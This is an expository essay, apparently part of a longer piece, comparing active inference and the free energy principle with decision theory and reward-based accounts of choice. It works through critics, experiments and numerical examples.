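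Building the preference distribution from the square root of the height instead of the height itself solves this. Kuhn allows for that, but he suspects that personal utility functions fit poorly with the physical principles from which active inference is supposed to follow. The change is mathematically harmless, but it requires someone to know the paraglider's attitude to risk before writing down his prior.

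Kuhn connects the two theories through a limit on deliberation, which requires the preference distribution to be the same for every action. Kuhn makes the preferred probability of an outcome proportional to its probability under the action times the exponential of its scaled utility. The utility must therefore contain the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability, or the preferred probability would vary with the action. For the diner, a good meal is then worth 0 at B and −0.22 at A, because at A it was certain. The two agents match because the utility function already favours unlikely outcomes.

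The slight difference Kuhn finds when states are hidden is the ambiguity term. Kuhn's agent would therefore be indifferent between the departure board that is right 80% of the time and the one that is always right, while expected free energy is 0.50 lower for the reliable one.

Sweeney and colleagues cover more ground. They connect expected free energy with Bayesian decision theory, resource rationality (the idea that people choose as well as their limited powers of thought allow), the maximum entropy principle, the theory of data compression, optimal control and reinforcement learning. Much of the connection runs through a rule for choosing between actions:

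π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(−γ G(a))

Here π₀ is the agent's habit and γ is its precision, not the discount factor. The same rule follows from minimising expected free energy with a limit on departures from habit, or from departing from habit as little as possible while keeping expected free energy below some level. None of these derivations depends on what G contains, so they all still hold if G is replaced by expected loss. Active inference therefore shares a way of choosing with these theories, but may or may not share their goal.

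Precision is also easy to confuse with the scale factor. Suppose the diner has a habit of going to A nine times out of ten. With her original preferences, she goes to A about 88% of the time at a precision of 1 and about 9% at a precision of 20. High precision makes her choices follow expected free energy more closely, and so makes her less like someone who only wants good meals, whereas a large scale factor makes her more like that person.

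### Optimal in what sense

Many proponents would reply that reward is the wrong standard. Since Dennis Lindley's work in the 1950s, statisticians have had a theory that ranks experiments by how much one can expect to learn from them. By that standard, running the most informative experiment is optimal, whatever reward follows. Wei's broader use of "Bayes optimal" includes this standard, and Sweeney and colleagues describe active inference as Bayesian decision theory extended by optimal design. On this view, the man at the departure board makes no mistake, and a theory that counts his choice as one is incomplete.

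Friston and colleagues treat the extra curiosity as a merit. In the limit of a large scale factor, their sophisticated agent behaves like an existing kind of reinforcement learner that plans with its own future beliefs. That learner can be given any reward function, whereas they think expected free energy follows from first principles about what an organism needs to persist, and those principles lead the agent to seek more information than its task requires. Wei reports that the derivation relies on the "precise agent" assumption that future actions and observations are equally unpredictable, and that nobody knows whether real environments satisfy it.

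Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore both at random and in a directed way, and tend to keep their options open. They add that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run. But this weakens the evidence for expected free energy, because a reward maximiser that plans for what it will learn also explores. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter would have to offer people information they can't use and see whether they pay more for it when they are more uncertain.

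Anyone who accepts both standards also needs a way to weigh them against each other. Sweeney and colleagues say that utility and information can be added because both are measured in nats. But the number of nats assigned to a good meal depends on a scale factor that neither decision theory nor the theory of experiments specifies. When the man is evenly undecided, he walks to the board if the factor is 1 and stays where he is if it is 2. He is Bayes-optimal in the broader sense either way.

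## What critics say the recasting leaves unexplained

### Decision theory in disguise

An active inference agent makes the same choices as a reward maximiser if we match its preference distribution to its utilities and set the scale factor so high that information hardly counts. Gershman asks what has then changed besides the names. He starts from the postulate that the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its prior probability. He finds this odd at first sight because many probable things are unpleasant. For example, someone born into poverty may think it very likely that she will go without basic goods.

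If a person thinks there is an 80% chance that she will be hungry next week, and we treat that forecast as her prior, hunger has a utility of −0.22 and eating well has a utility of −1.61, so she should prefer hunger. To avoid this, we have to give her another distribution in which hunger is rare, and the obvious way to choose it is to look at what she wants. Gershman writes that active inference is potentially just Bayesian decision theory "in disguise" as long as a theorist may pick the probabilities to suit the utilities.

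Proponents need some other reason for the agent to have that prior distribution. They usually say that evolution gave us the belief that bad states are improbable, because ancestors who spent much of their time in such states were less likely to reproduce. Gershman leaves open whether this is reasonable. He does argue that planning by inference is a notational variant of Bayesian decision theory when utilities and log probabilities coincide, as free energy theorists usually stipulate.

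In a footnote he says that utilities can always be written as log probabilities, but whether a person's beliefs match the preferences her behaviour reveals is an empirical question. (He cites *Perception, action and utility*, his 2012 chapter with Nathaniel Daw.) The passenger whose preference distribution gives the early train a probability of 0.665 could be tested as follows. Suppose the late train doesn't run today, and she has to dash for the early one with a 30% chance of catching it. As she sets off, somebody offers her a ticket for 50 pence that pays a pound if she makes it. If a single distribution serves as both her belief and her preference, she buys the ticket. If she keeps a separate forecast, she refuses. Active inference in its current form includes a separate forecast, so it predicts, as decision theory does, that she will refuse.

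A change of notation can still be useful. Gershman allows that planning by inference could lead to different approximations or a different mechanism in the brain, with observable consequences. For example, one common shortcut treats height and weight as independent once we know a person's sex, which produces systematic errors. If people plan by inference and use such a shortcut, their plans should go wrong in characteristic ways. But those errors would support the claim that people use the shortcut at least as much as the theory that they plan by inference.

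The charge also applies to only part of the theory. Gershman says that placing value on information is not distinctive, because ordinary decision theory also gives information value whenever choices come in sequence. This is true of information that somebody can use, but the man who isn't travelling can't use what the departure board shows him, and no reward defined on states, actions and observations reproduces his walks to it. Here active inference makes a claim about behaviour that could turn out to be false.

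### A principle that no behaviour could contradict

Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, objects more broadly to the general principle from which Friston derives active inference. Roughly, the principle is that anything that keeps itself in existence behaves as if it were minimising surprise, or the free energy that bounds it. Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on the brain, calls this an unfalsifiable tautology and says that its proponents, including Friston and Beren Millidge, agree. He argues that anything one can derive from the principle can also be derived from the premises behind it, which are about staying alive and intact.

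Being a tautology is no objection in itself, since every mathematical theorem is one in the same sense. Byrnes's test for a principle is whether people who try to do without it keep arriving at it anyway. Noether's theorem, which connects the symmetries of physical laws with conserved quantities, passes. A physicist who tried to prove without it that an isolated molecule keeps its angular momentum would end up more or less proving the theorem. Byrnes has yet to find a specific claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

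Byrnes illustrates this with a thermostat, which we can describe as predicting a constant temperature and switching on the heater to make the prediction come true. Suppose that its metal coil is a bit sticky, or that the heater comes on only if two thermostats agree, or that it can start only once an hour. Byrnes bets that people will see at once what happens if they think in terms of feedback, but will struggle if they think in terms of predictions. Similarly, he says that if a reward-learning algorithm makes a lizard seek warm places when it is cold and cool places when it is hot, we understand the behaviour better by thinking about the reward.

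Byrnes also distinguishes two senses of prediction, a distinction that matters directly for replacing rewards with beliefs. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather makes predictions in a different sense from the thermostat, because it builds a signal now to match something that will happen later. Byrnes thinks the literature on the principle confuses the two senses. He also argues that a brain needs at least partly different algorithms for correcting its predictions and for acting on the world, even though a single equation can cover both. After a failed forecast, the outcome shows what the right forecast would have been, but nothing after a failed action shows what the right action would have been.

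One reader replied that the same complaints apply to Hamiltonian mechanics, a reformulation of classical physics that covers atoms and stars alike and describes simple systems unintuitively. Byrnes answered that Hamiltonian mechanics passes his test, because nobody can do much physics without running into it. Another reader conceded that the free energy principle is a tautology but denied that active inference is one, since it is a theory of how agents choose and doesn't follow from the principle. This seems right, and Byrnes himself complains partly that writers add assumptions to the principle without making that clear. For instance, some write that an organism must learn a model of its environment to minimise free energy, but the principle would also apply to an organism that had evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings and had nothing to learn.

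Gershman describes a similar defence, that observations can't refute a principle because it is a set of consistent statements in a formal system, whereas a theory connects such statements to things one can observe. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston compares describing the brain as making inferences to describing the moon as a sphere, which is exactly right for calculating its orbit but no use for choosing where to land. He says that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. But one of those interpretations may be that the animal pursues reward, in which case the equivalence is no reason to prefer beliefs to rewards.

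One can still ask whether a given animal meets the principle's conditions. Friston and colleagues derive the principle "under ergodic assumptions", which roughly means that, in the long run, the share of time a system spends in each state settles to the probability of that state. An animal that grows up, ages and dies can meet this condition only approximately.

If nobody can test the principle itself, any testable predictions have to come from the models that people build with it. Gershman concludes that the principle's distinctive claims change with the assumptions made. The diner's choice among three restaurants shows this. With a fixed preference for good meals 80% of the time, she chooses the restaurant that serves them 80% of the time. If we instead use her own forecast for each restaurant as the prior, all three have an expected free energy of zero and she is indifferent. *Prediction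 in action*, a review of active inference, acknowledges the common criticism that it is hard to derive distinct, falsifiable predictions from the framework.

A flexible theory can regain some content through statistical model comparison. Suppose we watch the diner choose ten times between the reliable restaurant A and the less reliable B. One researcher assumes only that she has some fixed tendency to choose B, and treats every tendency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each possible number of visits to B, from none to ten, then has a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09. A second researcher assumes a tendency of 80%. If she goes to B eight times, that result has a probability of 0.30 under his model, about 3.3 times its probability under the vague model. If she goes three times, the probability under his model is 0.0008, less than a hundredth of that under the vague model.

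A vague model can never be badly wrong, so a good fit is only weak evidence for it. Researchers often approximate Bayesian model comparison with the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a model by how probable the fitted model makes the data and deducts a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The claim that some prior fits the behaviour is too vague to score this way unless it specifies a family of priors and the number of parameters in that family.

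### Snacks and colours

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, including Friston, ran a comparison of this kind in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015). Twenty students at the University of Salzburg, who had agreed not to eat for at least three and a half hours beforehand, rated 18 snacks, and the researchers kept the six in the middle of each student's ranking. Each student then made 300 choices between pairs of lotteries. A lottery contained one to four different snacks, each equally likely to be the prize, and at the end the researchers played out one of the chosen lotteries for real. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks.

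Suppose a student likes all six snacks equally, so her preference distribution gives each a probability of 1/6. The table shows how she rates each lottery and how often she would choose it over a single-snack lottery if her precision is 1.

| Snacks in the lottery | Expected log preference | Entropy | Divergence from preferences | Chance of choosing it over one snack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.79 | 0 | 1.79 | 0.50 |
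| 2 | −1.79 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −1.79 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

An expected utility maximiser would be indifferent in every row. The active inference model also fixes a trade-off between liking and variety, under which a student should take a single favourite over four snacks only if its log preference is more than 1.39 above the average of the four. Her choices can therefore reveal her scale factor, unlike those of an expected utility maximiser.

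Schwartenbeck and colleagues first predicted each student's choices from how the lotteries differed in expected utility (based on the student's ratings), variance of the utilities and entropy. All 20 students tended to choose the higher expected utility. Sixteen also leaned towards higher entropy, 14 of them significantly, while three significantly avoided it. Comparing the regressions with and without entropy, the researchers estimated a 0.99 probability that the version with entropy describes more people than the version without it.

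They then fitted two models of choice, an expected utility model and the same model with an entropy term added. The model with entropy scored better for 15 of the 20 students. Its total lead was about 276 points, but about 182 of those came from one student. A method of group comparison that limits the influence of such outliers still strongly favoured the model with entropy. In trials where that model clearly preferred one lottery and the expected utility model did not, the students chose as the entropy model predicted 75% of the time. However, the researchers had fitted both models to these same students' choices, so this figure doesn't show how well the entropy model would predict new ones.

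The result counts against the view that people choose between lotteries by averaging how much they like the prizes, but it's weaker evidence that they minimise surprise. Since every snack in a lottery was equally likely, entropy depended only on the number of snacks, so the experiment can't separate a taste for uncertain outcomes from a taste for more pictures on the screen. A reward for choosing the lottery with more snacks would produce the same pattern. Schwartenbeck and colleagues don't deny that a utility model could accommodate this, but they argue that surprise minimisation implies the preference for entropy, whereas a utility theorist has to add it as an extra assumption. This is a fair point in favour of their model, but the three students who avoided variety are as hard to explain with it as the others are with expected utility.

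The researchers describe choosing more snacks as keeping options open, but a student with four snacks in her lottery didn't get to choose among them at the end. This makes the experiment a better test, because variety couldn't help her with any later decision.

In a control experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw a square in one of the colours. They also tended to choose the larger sets. Schwartenbeck and colleagues regard this as outside the domain of economic theory, because participants gained nothing from the colours. But the colour preferences estimated from the choices closely matched participants' later ratings, so participants did have likes and dislikes that a utility function could represent. The tendency to choose larger sets remained after the analysis accounted for these preferences.

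### The two-step task

A later test used the two-step task, which other researchers had designed for a different purpose. A player first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its own second stage with probability 0.7, and otherwise to the other option's second stage. There the player chooses again, with a probability of winning that drifts over time. Because the odds keep changing, the player may benefit from revisiting an option they haven't tried for a while.

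*Active inference and the two-step task* (Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg, 2022) reanalysed four public datasets, with 197, 36, 24 and 21 participants. It compared an active inference model with the standard reinforcement learning model of the task, which combines planning with habit-like repetition of rewarded actions. Active inference described the choices better in the two smallest datasets, where participants had received especially thorough explanations of the task. In the two larger ones, which model scored better depended on how heavily the score penalised extra parameters.

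The active inference model has a parameter that acts as the scale factor. At 0 the player seeks only information, and at 1 the preference distribution gives a win a probability of 0.88. At 10, the highest value allowed, information has almost no influence. Most estimates fell either below 1 or close to 10, and Gijsen and colleagues conclude that about half the participants were sensitive to information gain. Participants with high values earned slightly more in most datasets, including 11.9% more in one of the two where active inference had won.

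The comparison has a weakness that the snack experiment avoided. The active inference model learns a whole probability distribution for each option, while the reinforcement learning model learns a single number, so a better fit may come from how the model learns rather than how it chooses. Gijsen and colleagues say that the way it learns probably contributed. The models also evaluate a first choice differently. The reinforcement learning model uses the better option in each second stage, whereas the active inference model adds up the expected free energies of both. Even for the participants with low values, the active inference model only partly reproduced the pattern of exploration in the data.

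The task also makes reward and information hard to tell apart, because players learn only about the options they choose and tend to choose the ones that give more reward. According to Gijsen and colleagues, Horvath and others avoided this problem by not showing people the reward on some trials, and found that they were sensitive to expected information gain. But when a game continues, players can usually use what they learn, so they may seek information to gain more reward later rather than for its own sake.

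More parameters make a good fit less informative. The model in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (2025) has a separate adjustable weight for each of the three terms in its expected free energy. If the two weights on information are zero, the model is a reward maximiser. A good fit therefore supports active inference only to the extent that the fitted values of those two weights differ from zero. Even then, it supports a claim about curiosity, not the claim that beliefs can replace rewards.

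### Explaining what the agent wants

All these models take a person's preferences as given, from ratings or from the choices themselves. Friston and colleagues object that reward functions are circular. The objection is fair when someone infers a reward function from an animal's choices and then cites that function as the cause of those choices. It is weaker when the reward function comes from another source, such as a person's ratings of snacks.

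Explaining behavior by prior beliefs can be circular too. On this account, a lizard crawls into the sun because it believes that it will be warm. Friston and colleagues say that the value of an observed state is the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent occupies it. But the lizard is usually warm because it crawls into the sun. If we kept a lizard in a cage that was cold 90% of the time and measured how often it was in each state, cold would have a higher value (−0.11) than warmth (−2.30), yet the lizard might still head for the sun if we opened the door.

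So the probabilities can't come from what happens to this particular lizard, and Friston and colleagues look for them at higher levels. The brain infers the causes of current sensations through its activity, learns the regularities behind them by changing the connections between neurons, and selects between whole models through slower changes. Each level supplies priors to the one below. Natural selection may do the same over generations, and they argue that all the levels maximise the evidence for the animal's model, averaged over time.

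Selection does resemble Bayesian inference. Suppose half the lizards in a population seek warmth, and 80% of those survive to breed, compared with 60% of the rest. If survivors of both kinds have the same number of young, the share of warmth-seekers in the next generation is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 0.57. This is Bayes' theorem, with the old share as the prior and survival as the likelihood. After ten generations, the share is about 95%.

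However, a lizard with more evidence for its model does not necessarily survive better. A lizard that gave cold a probability of 0.99 and never left a cold hole would have an average surprise of 0.01. A lizard that expects warmth with probability 0.9, and is warm 90% of the time, has an average surprise of 0.33. While both were alive, the lizard in the hole would have more evidence for its model each day, but it would leave no descendants. Critics call this the dark-room problem. A proponent can reply that a lizard in a hole soon starves, and that starving is very surprising for a lizard. That is true if the lizard expects to be well fed, but that expectation also needs explaining, and the explanation is that lizards without it left fewer young.

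The evolutionary assumption that Gershman describes is also too weak to support the identity between utility and log probability. It gives us reason to think that our ancestors were seldom in disastrous states, but not that how often they were in a state measures how much we want it. Suppose a lizard sleeps half the time and mates for one hour a year. The logarithms of these frequencies are −0.69 and −9.08, so by this measure mating would be far worse than sleeping. One could make the prior depend on circumstances, so that mating is probable in spring when a mate is nearby, but choosing that prior requires already knowing what lizards want in spring.

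None of this favours rewards over priors, since a liking for warmth could have spread in the same way as a belief that one will be warm. The prior's advantage is that a probability distribution fits naturally into a hierarchical model, where a higher level can have its own distribution over possible priors and Bayes' theorem can update both. This helps theorists model how wants change, though they still have to specify what evidence the higher level learns from.

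Friston and colleagues use the reader of their paper as a test case, and they think it would be difficult to write down a reward function that explains why you are reading it. They say you read because you believe that reading will reduce your uncertainty, and they simulate an agent that moves its eyes for this reason. But Gershman treats information gain as one possible utility, so a reward for information, which would have to depend on the reader's beliefs, gives the same answer. This also raises the question of why anyone wants less uncertainty. Friston and colleagues trace this to an assumption that living things must keep their states within limits, which is easier for an animal that knows what is going on around it.

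The recasting ultimately explains behavior by organisms staying within their usual limits, not by their leaving descendants, and the two can conflict. Pacific salmon swim upriver, stop eating, spawn and die, though a salmon that stayed at sea would keep itself within its usual limits for longer. One can call the journey unsurprising for a salmon because all its ancestors made it, but they all did so because the fish that stayed at sea had no young. A biologist would explain a reward for swimming upriver the same way.

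### Expecting an outcome and wanting it

Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023) argue in *The utilitarian brain* that what people want doesn't reduce to what they expect or to what they could learn. People have died for political causes that they knew to be hopeless. A student may think that she will probably fail an exam and study for it anyway. A doctor choosing a test for cancer accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a single case, because a false alarm does little harm and a missed cancer can be fatal. Researchers, by contrast, usually cap the rate of false positives at 5% and let the rate of missed findings go as high as 20%. In each case, how bad an outcome would be matters separately from how likely it is.

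Information does no better as a substitute for utility. Someone who sees the outline of a large animal at night that could be a deer or a leopard will usually keep away rather than find out which it is. People also sometimes forget painful things on purpose, which leaves them knowing less. Hemmatian and colleagues consider a choice between a familiar restaurant with decent food and a new one that is equally likely to be terrible or great. A wish to learn favours the new one, while a wish to avoid prediction errors favours the familiar one. Saying that the agent expects "having eaten good food" brings utility back in through the word "good". If a theorist may redefine what the agent expects in every case, the theory becomes almost untestable.

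They unfairly attribute to Gershman the view that reward is information gain. His paper treats information gain as one special case of utility and also discusses outcomes that are good or bad in themselves. The rest of their argument depends on which theory they are criticising. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, distinguish two theories in the literature with very different accounts of motivation. In one, "optimistic" priors lead the agent to predict that things will go well, and it acts to make the prediction come true. In the other, the agent compares courses of action by their expected free energy.

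The hopeless cause and the unlikely exam are serious problems for optimistic priors, since the agent has to believe something that it has good evidence against. An agent with a separate preference distribution avoids both. The student can forecast a pass with probability 0.2 and still give it 0.99 in her preferences. Such an agent also avoids the leopard problem. Finding out which animal is there is worth at most 0.69 nats, while a 50% chance of being mauled carries an expected penalty of about 6.9 nats if the preference distribution gives mauling a probability of one in a million.

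Hemmatian and colleagues accept this. They exempt models with a separate preference distribution from their criticism and call them a promising way forward, but add that such models no longer reduce decision-making to the free energy principle, because preference is an independent ingredient. Proponents can agree with this if they only want a good theory of choice, but not if they want to do without anything like utility, since the preference distribution contains what the utility function used to.

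Their own proposal has a separate term for each ingredient. In the notation used here, the value of an action is

V(a) = α [Σ Q(o | a) U(o) − U₀] − β D(Q(o | a) ‖ B(o))

where U₀ is the utility of the status quo and B is what the agent expects in that situation before it acts. The weights α and β depend on the context, and researchers would have to estimate them in each study. Hemmatian and colleagues leave the details of how to do so, and of how to test the model, to a future article.

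Suppose this diner expects a terrible meal with probability 0.1, a decent one with 0.8 and a great one with 0.1 when she goes out, and that these have utilities of 0, 2 and 5. The familiar restaurant is certain to be decent, so its expected utility is 2 and its divergence from B is 0.22. The new one has an expected utility of 2.5 and a divergence of 1.61. If α and β are both 1, she goes to the familiar place. If α stays at 1 and β falls below about 0.36, she tries the new one.

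When β is above zero and the utility of a meal doesn't depend on where she eats it, we can rewrite this two-factor model with a single preference distribution. Let P(o) be proportional to B(o) exp(αU(o)/β). Then V(a) equals −β D(Q(o | a) ‖ P(o)) plus a constant that doesn't depend on the action. With both weights at 1, P gives terrible, decent and great meals probabilities of 0.005, 0.28 and 0.71, and a diner who minimises the divergence from P still chooses the familiar restaurant. In this case, the alternative model that Hemmatian and colleagues offer ranks actions by the same divergence from preferences that active inference already uses. When β = 0, the diner cares only about utility and the formula for P breaks down.

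The rewriting, though, loses the distinction between what a person expects and what she likes. A second diner might expect all three kinds of meal equally often and give them utilities of 0, 4.08 and 5. Her preference distribution is the same as the first diner's, so the two always choose alike, as Ruth and Tom did with their different beliefs and losses. But the first diner chooses a decent meal largely because she is used to it, and the second because she likes it nearly as much as a great one. We could tell them apart by asking each what she expects from an evening out and how much she would enjoy each meal, and the two-factor model can represent both answers.
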